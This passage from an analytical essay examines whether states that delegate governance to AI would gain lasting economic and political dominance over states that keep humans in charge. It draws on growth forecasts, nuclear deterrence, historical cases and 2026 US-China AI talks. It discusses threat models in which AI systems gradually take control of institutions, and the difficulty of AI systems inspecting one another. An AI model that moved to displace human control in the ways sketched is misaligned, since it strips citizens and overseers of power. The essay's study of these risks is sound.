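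In Aldasoro and colleagues' highest forecast, AI adds 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. At that rate, the delegating states would reach a two-thirds share in thirty years, but only if the other states gained nothing from AI. If the other states adopted the same tools under human control and got four-fifths of the benefit, the growth gap would shrink to about 0.8 points, and the delegating states would need more than fifty years to reach half. On Goldman Sachs's forecast, they would need about sixty years to reach half even if the other states had no AI.

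Only growth as fast as Hanson describes would change this picture completely. A group of states growing at 45 per cent a year while the rest grew at 2 would go from 40 to 90 per cent of world output in about seven years. Delegation, and not just having AI, would produce a gap that large only if keeping humans in control prevented the other states from accelerating at all.

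## What a secure state keeps if it refuses to delegate

In the three-state example, B kept people in charge and fought no wars, but its share of world influence fell from 40 per cent to 27 per cent after 20 years and to less than 7 per cent after 68. Suppose B also has missile submarines that no enemy can find. Its government still rules all of its territory under its own laws. Voters can dismiss ministers, judges can overrule them, and people decide on budgets and the use of force. The country also keeps getting richer.

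A country can grow richer and still get less of something in fixed supply, such as a scarce metal. If all countries spend the same fraction of their income on the metal, each gets a share of it equal to its share of world output. B's purchases of the metal would fall by about a third over the twenty years, while its people bought more mass-produced goods.

B also loses influence over shared rules. Suppose its law requires a working stop button on every automated system. While B buys 40 per cent of the world's goods, foreign companies will probably fit the button to everything they sell. If its share falls to 7 per cent, they may charge B extra for a special version or stop selling there.

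### Sweden without an empire

Rendall uses Sweden as an example of a state that became safer by leaving the contest for influence. In the seventeenth century, Sweden ruled Finland, much of the Baltic coast and parts of northern Germany. Russia and its allies took most of this empire in a war that ended in 1721. Sweden still attacked Russia in 1741 and 1788, but it regained nothing and lost Finland in 1809. It has fought no war of its own since 1814, and by the 1970s it was one of the richest countries in the world.

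The withdrawal was therefore less of a choice than Rendall's short account suggests, and Sweden lost territory, including Finland, in the process. A state with a secure arsenal could expect to keep its territory. It might also avoid a concession like the one Sweden made between 1940 and 1943, when it let German soldiers make more than two million journeys on its railways, mostly to and from occupied Norway.

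In the late 1960s Swedish scientists traced the acid killing fish in the country's lakes largely to sulphur from chimneys in Britain and continental Europe. Sweden could clean only its own chimneys, and an arsenal would not have helped it with the rest. It publicised the research and hosted the first large UN conference on the environment in 1972. European governments signed a convention on air pollution in 1979, and in 1985 many of them promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. Britain, one of the main sources, refused to join them. Sweden had influenced its neighbours by persuasion, but it took nearly twenty years and depended on their consent.

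A state that wants to shape AI is in a similar position. Keeping people in charge protects its citizens from mistakes its own AI systems would otherwise make, but not from a foreign system that crashes a shared financial market or attacks computers abroad. Nor can the state deter an accident by threatening retaliation. Sweden could at least treat its acidified lakes with lime while it argued its case. If the worst failures of AI were sudden or permanent, a state with little influence would have to persuade the delegating states before anything had gone wrong, when its evidence would be weakest.

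### Resources that nobody owns yet

A secure arsenal protects what a state already has, but Davidson points out in his essay for Forethought that a country could also pull ahead by taking things that belong to nobody. He mentions the high seas and patents, but his main example is space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest might multiply its output enormously if it had enough raw materials.

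If each country claimed new resources in proportion to its output, nobody's share would change at first, but Davidson argues that a temporary lead could become permanent. Normally a leader's growth slows as it nears the limits of technology, and the others catch up by copying, but they cannot copy energy that another country already controls. A country that had 90 per cent of world output when countries claimed the solar system's resources could keep 90 per cent of those resources even after every country had the same machines. B would get 40 per cent if countries divided the resources at the start, but less than 7 per cent if they did so after 68 years.

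The leader might also take more than its proportional share of the new resources, if whoever arrived first could keep the others out. Davidson does not settle whether this would happen. Other countries would have reason to resist, because they could foresee that the leader would become strong enough to dominate them. He suggests that the leader might reassure them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty. But a state with a secure second strike would be giving up its share of the resources for little in return, since its weapons already largely protect its sovereignty.

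A secure state's weapons would not help it much in a dispute over solar collectors near Mercury, because few people would believe a threat to destroy cities over them. International law offers some protection. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from appropriating any part of space, although American law has let companies own what they extract there since 2015. The law is also weak when the states that can use a resource disagree with those that cannot. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries, including Colombia, Kenya and Indonesia, claimed the stretches of orbit above them where communications satellites stay above a fixed point on Earth, but the countries that had satellites ignored the claim.

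### Voters, workers and the freedom to compete less

A government may accept such losses because its voters care more about other things. Rendall explains this with *multilevel selection*, an idea from biology in which groups compete with one another while their members compete within them. The two contests can favour different traits. For example, a company does well if its staff work long hours for low pay and never leave for a rival, but an employee usually does better by putting his own interests first.

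Nationalism once put states in this position. It had made revolutionary France much stronger, but it threatened Europe's ruling dynasties, so monarchs removed or sidelined politicians who tried to use it. Nationalism could strengthen a country abroad, but it began to help politicians at home only in the late nineteenth century, when governments had learned to turn national feeling to their own advantage.

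Rendall argues that political competition within a democracy tends to favour caution. Most people care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more, and voters are taxed to fund wars and may die in them. A free press also makes it harder to pass off a war of ambition as self-defence. Cautious politicians therefore tend to win elections, and their countries forgo some wars that would have increased their influence.

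If states compete for influence, as Rendall thinks, more ambitious rivals should gradually push such countries aside. He explains why this has not happened by comparing democracies with worker-managed firms. A conventional company answers to shareholders, who may accept some risk of bankruptcy for a higher expected profit. Workers who run their own firm could lose their jobs and savings together, so they tend to put its survival first. The Marxist writer Rosa Luxemburg predicted that competition would force these firms either to exploit their workers as other companies did or to fail.

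The firms' long survival counts against her prediction, and Rendall suggests several reasons why they have lasted. People who share in a firm's earnings have more reason to work hard and to see that their colleagues do. The firm can therefore spend less on supervision, and its workers share information more readily. Rendall thinks democracies benefited in the same way during the Cold War. The Soviet Union competed harder for influence, but Western countries were so much more productive that they did not have to compete as hard.

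The United States is an awkward exception to Rendall's account, because it is a democracy and, by his own description, more expansionist than its security requires. His evidence also concerns war, and voters who dislike war might still welcome a government that delegated to AI and cut their taxes. But his argument does show that states can sometimes depart from the most competitive policy without suffering for it. A state that kept humans in charge could hold its position if that choice also brought benefits, such as fewer disasters or greater public trust.

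### When a government no longer needs its citizens

Both parts of Rendall's explanation depend on people being useful. Voters can restrain a government only while they can remove it, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this power weakens when a state no longer needs its people as workers and soldiers. The economic advantage also weakens if machines do most of the work, because it then matters much less whether employees are motivated or share what they know. States might therefore have less freedom to hold back from competition just as the pressure to compete grows.

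Refusing to delegate does not by itself prevent this. A state could use AI for most of its labour and policing while a president and a few officials made every important decision, which would keep humans in control but exclude most citizens. The leaders might resemble Rendall's shareholders, able to gamble for influence because other people would bear much of the loss. Or they might become more cautious because they would have a great deal to lose. North Korea's ruling family, for example, has put its own survival ahead of growth for decades.

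To keep the freedom that Rendall describes, a state would therefore have to protect elections, courts and the right to organise, as well as human decision-making. Even then, it might face a more dangerous rival than before. If delegation freed A's leaders from their voters, A might pursue influence more aggressively than a democracy of the same size would.

### Why the leaders might refuse to lose control

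*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online post from 2025, objects to the claim that competition would take power from everybody. It puts the number of people who control the leading states and companies in the dozens, and asks why they would compete so hard that they lost control themselves.

The objection assumes that developers have largely solved *alignment*, meaning that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them want. Leaders could then ask truthful AI advisers where their policies were heading, and the advisers would warn them. The leaders would have strong selfish reasons to stop. Few people would need to agree, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. The author accepts that ordinary citizens could lose their power. He thinks everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than a small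 group taking it all or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

Kulveit replied under the post that the people at the top control much less than this suggests. A president works through institutions that limit what he can do, and in Kulveit's view the person nominally in charge is often more like the institution's servant. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from officials who collected customs for the king in the thirteenth century. The king then had a large say in the charges and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the monarch's name, but the monarch no longer decides what happens to the money.

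Kulveit argues that if AI systems served the American government as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the systems served the president personally, the country would be on its way to dictatorship, and citizens and the rest of the state would resist. Another reader objected that British kings had not lost their power gently. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind. This history makes the comparison with British kings weaker evidence that rulers can lose control gradually and hardly notice.

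Another of the paper's authors answered that leaders might accept a bad bargain knowingly. Someone might choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let an AI take over afterwards. Each person who did so would put pressure on the rest, because those who held back could lose their influence long before the hundred years were up. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

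The post also gives objections to its own argument, and the one about inspection seems the hardest to answer. If each country asked its own AI to check that the other's systems would keep a promise, the inspecting AI would need to see the other side's training data and code. The other country would refuse because it could not be sure that the inspector would keep its secrets, so each AI would have to pass an inspection before anyone would trust it to carry one out.

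A small repeated game shows why inspection matters. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 3 a year to each government and mutual delegation 1. A government that delegates while the other holds back gets 5, and the other gets nothing. Each government values next year's payoff at a fraction *δ* of this year's. If cheating goes unnoticed for *n* years and the victim then delegates permanently, restraint is at least as good as cheating when

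*δ*ⁿ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2

A patient government with *δ* = 0.9 would keep its promise as long as the other side could discover cheating within six years. With *δ* = 0.7, as for a leader who cares mainly about the next election, two years of secrecy would be enough to make cheating worthwhile. The calculation also assumes that the victim can catch up after discovering the cheating. If the cheater's lead were already permanent, the threat to delegate in return would no longer deter cheating.

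The objection therefore gives much stronger reason to think that leaders would want to keep control than that they could trust one another enough to keep it. It also gives citizens little reason to feel reassured, since a few people could keep all the power even if the objection is correct.

### How leaders acted in 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

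On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen meeting would be the third between Trump and Xi that year, with a fourth expected in December. So, as the objection supposes, there are few leaders to coordinate and they meet repeatedly. They also reached their loose understanding about human involvement in major military operations at the Shenzhen meeting.

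None of this limits how much either government delegates in the rest of its work, or how fast its companies develop AI. The Straits Times also reports that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (CBS News, 2026) quotes him as saying that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He feared losing a lead over rivals, as the displacement argument predicts. But he may not believe that AI threatens his own control, and if so, he has not yet faced the choice that the objection describes.

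Some company leaders asked for a slower pace. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment and agreed on the need to pace development, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). These companies were willing to accept scrutiny on their own but wanted others to slow down with them, as people do when they see a shared danger and do not trust their rivals to stop.

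The agreement to report incidents has a precedent in the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline may have made accidental war less likely, but it did not stop the arms race. The two governments signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August 1963, but did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, by which time the Soviet stockpile of warheads had more than tripled.

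### Whether a share can become too small for refusal

Leicht thinks a country can fall so far behind that its independence becomes nominal. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that Europeans might remain well off in absolute terms and still not live in "sovereign nations in a relevant sense". Their economies would rely on American AI and on goods made with it, and the United States could do them far more harm by cutting them off than they could do in return. If it then wanted their land, a military base or a natural resource, they would have little power to refuse.

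Leicht was answering a question about France and England, but both have nuclear weapons, which makes the demand for land less plausible. France is more secure than Britain because it builds its own missiles. Britain draws its missiles from a stock it shares with the United States and relies on an American base to maintain them, so its deterrent could decay if that help ended.

By a rough calculation, a state could keep paying for a deterrent even if its share of world output became very small. France produces about 3 per cent of world output and spends roughly a quarter of one per cent of its own output on nuclear forces. If the cost of staying secure rises in line with the world economy, because richer rivals spend more on finding submarines, a state with 0.3 per cent of world output would have to spend 2.5 per cent of its income on its deterrent. A state with 0.05 per cent would have to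 spend 15 per cent, about what the CIA thought the Soviet Union spent on all its armed forces. A technical breakthrough in finding submarines could end the state's security much sooner, however much it could spend.

Building AI under national control costs far more. Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies could build a leading model for about $500 billion over four years, and that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion. The European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea could afford this together, since it is less than half a per cent of their combined output each year. He doubts they will. The project would need American chips and, at first, American coding tools, which Washington could withhold.

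A country that could not build such a system might keep people in charge of its ministries but depend on a foreign company for the tools they used. Leicht would prefer countries to offer American companies data centres in return for equal access to their models, and to keep control of factories and machines that those companies need. This would give a small economy some leverage beyond its share of world output, as ASML gives the Netherlands today.

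So there is no single share below which a state stops being independent. A state becomes less able to refuse as it loses its own supply of essentials, and it may lose some of them while its share is still quite large. Even then, a dominant power would be more likely to demand minerals or bases than to insist that the weaker state let machines run its courts.

So unequal influence does not imply that every state will delegate. B could fall to 1 per cent of world influence and still keep people in charge, as long as its deterrent held and its citizens still wanted people in charge. Unequal influence can support the claim that delegating states would come to steer the world, if delegation gives them a lasting advantage in growth. But even if votes in an institution like the IMF matched output exactly, and major decisions needed 85 per cent of the vote, B and C together could block those decisions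 for about 55 years. They could use this veto to bargain for limits on delegation and for a share of any unclaimed resources.
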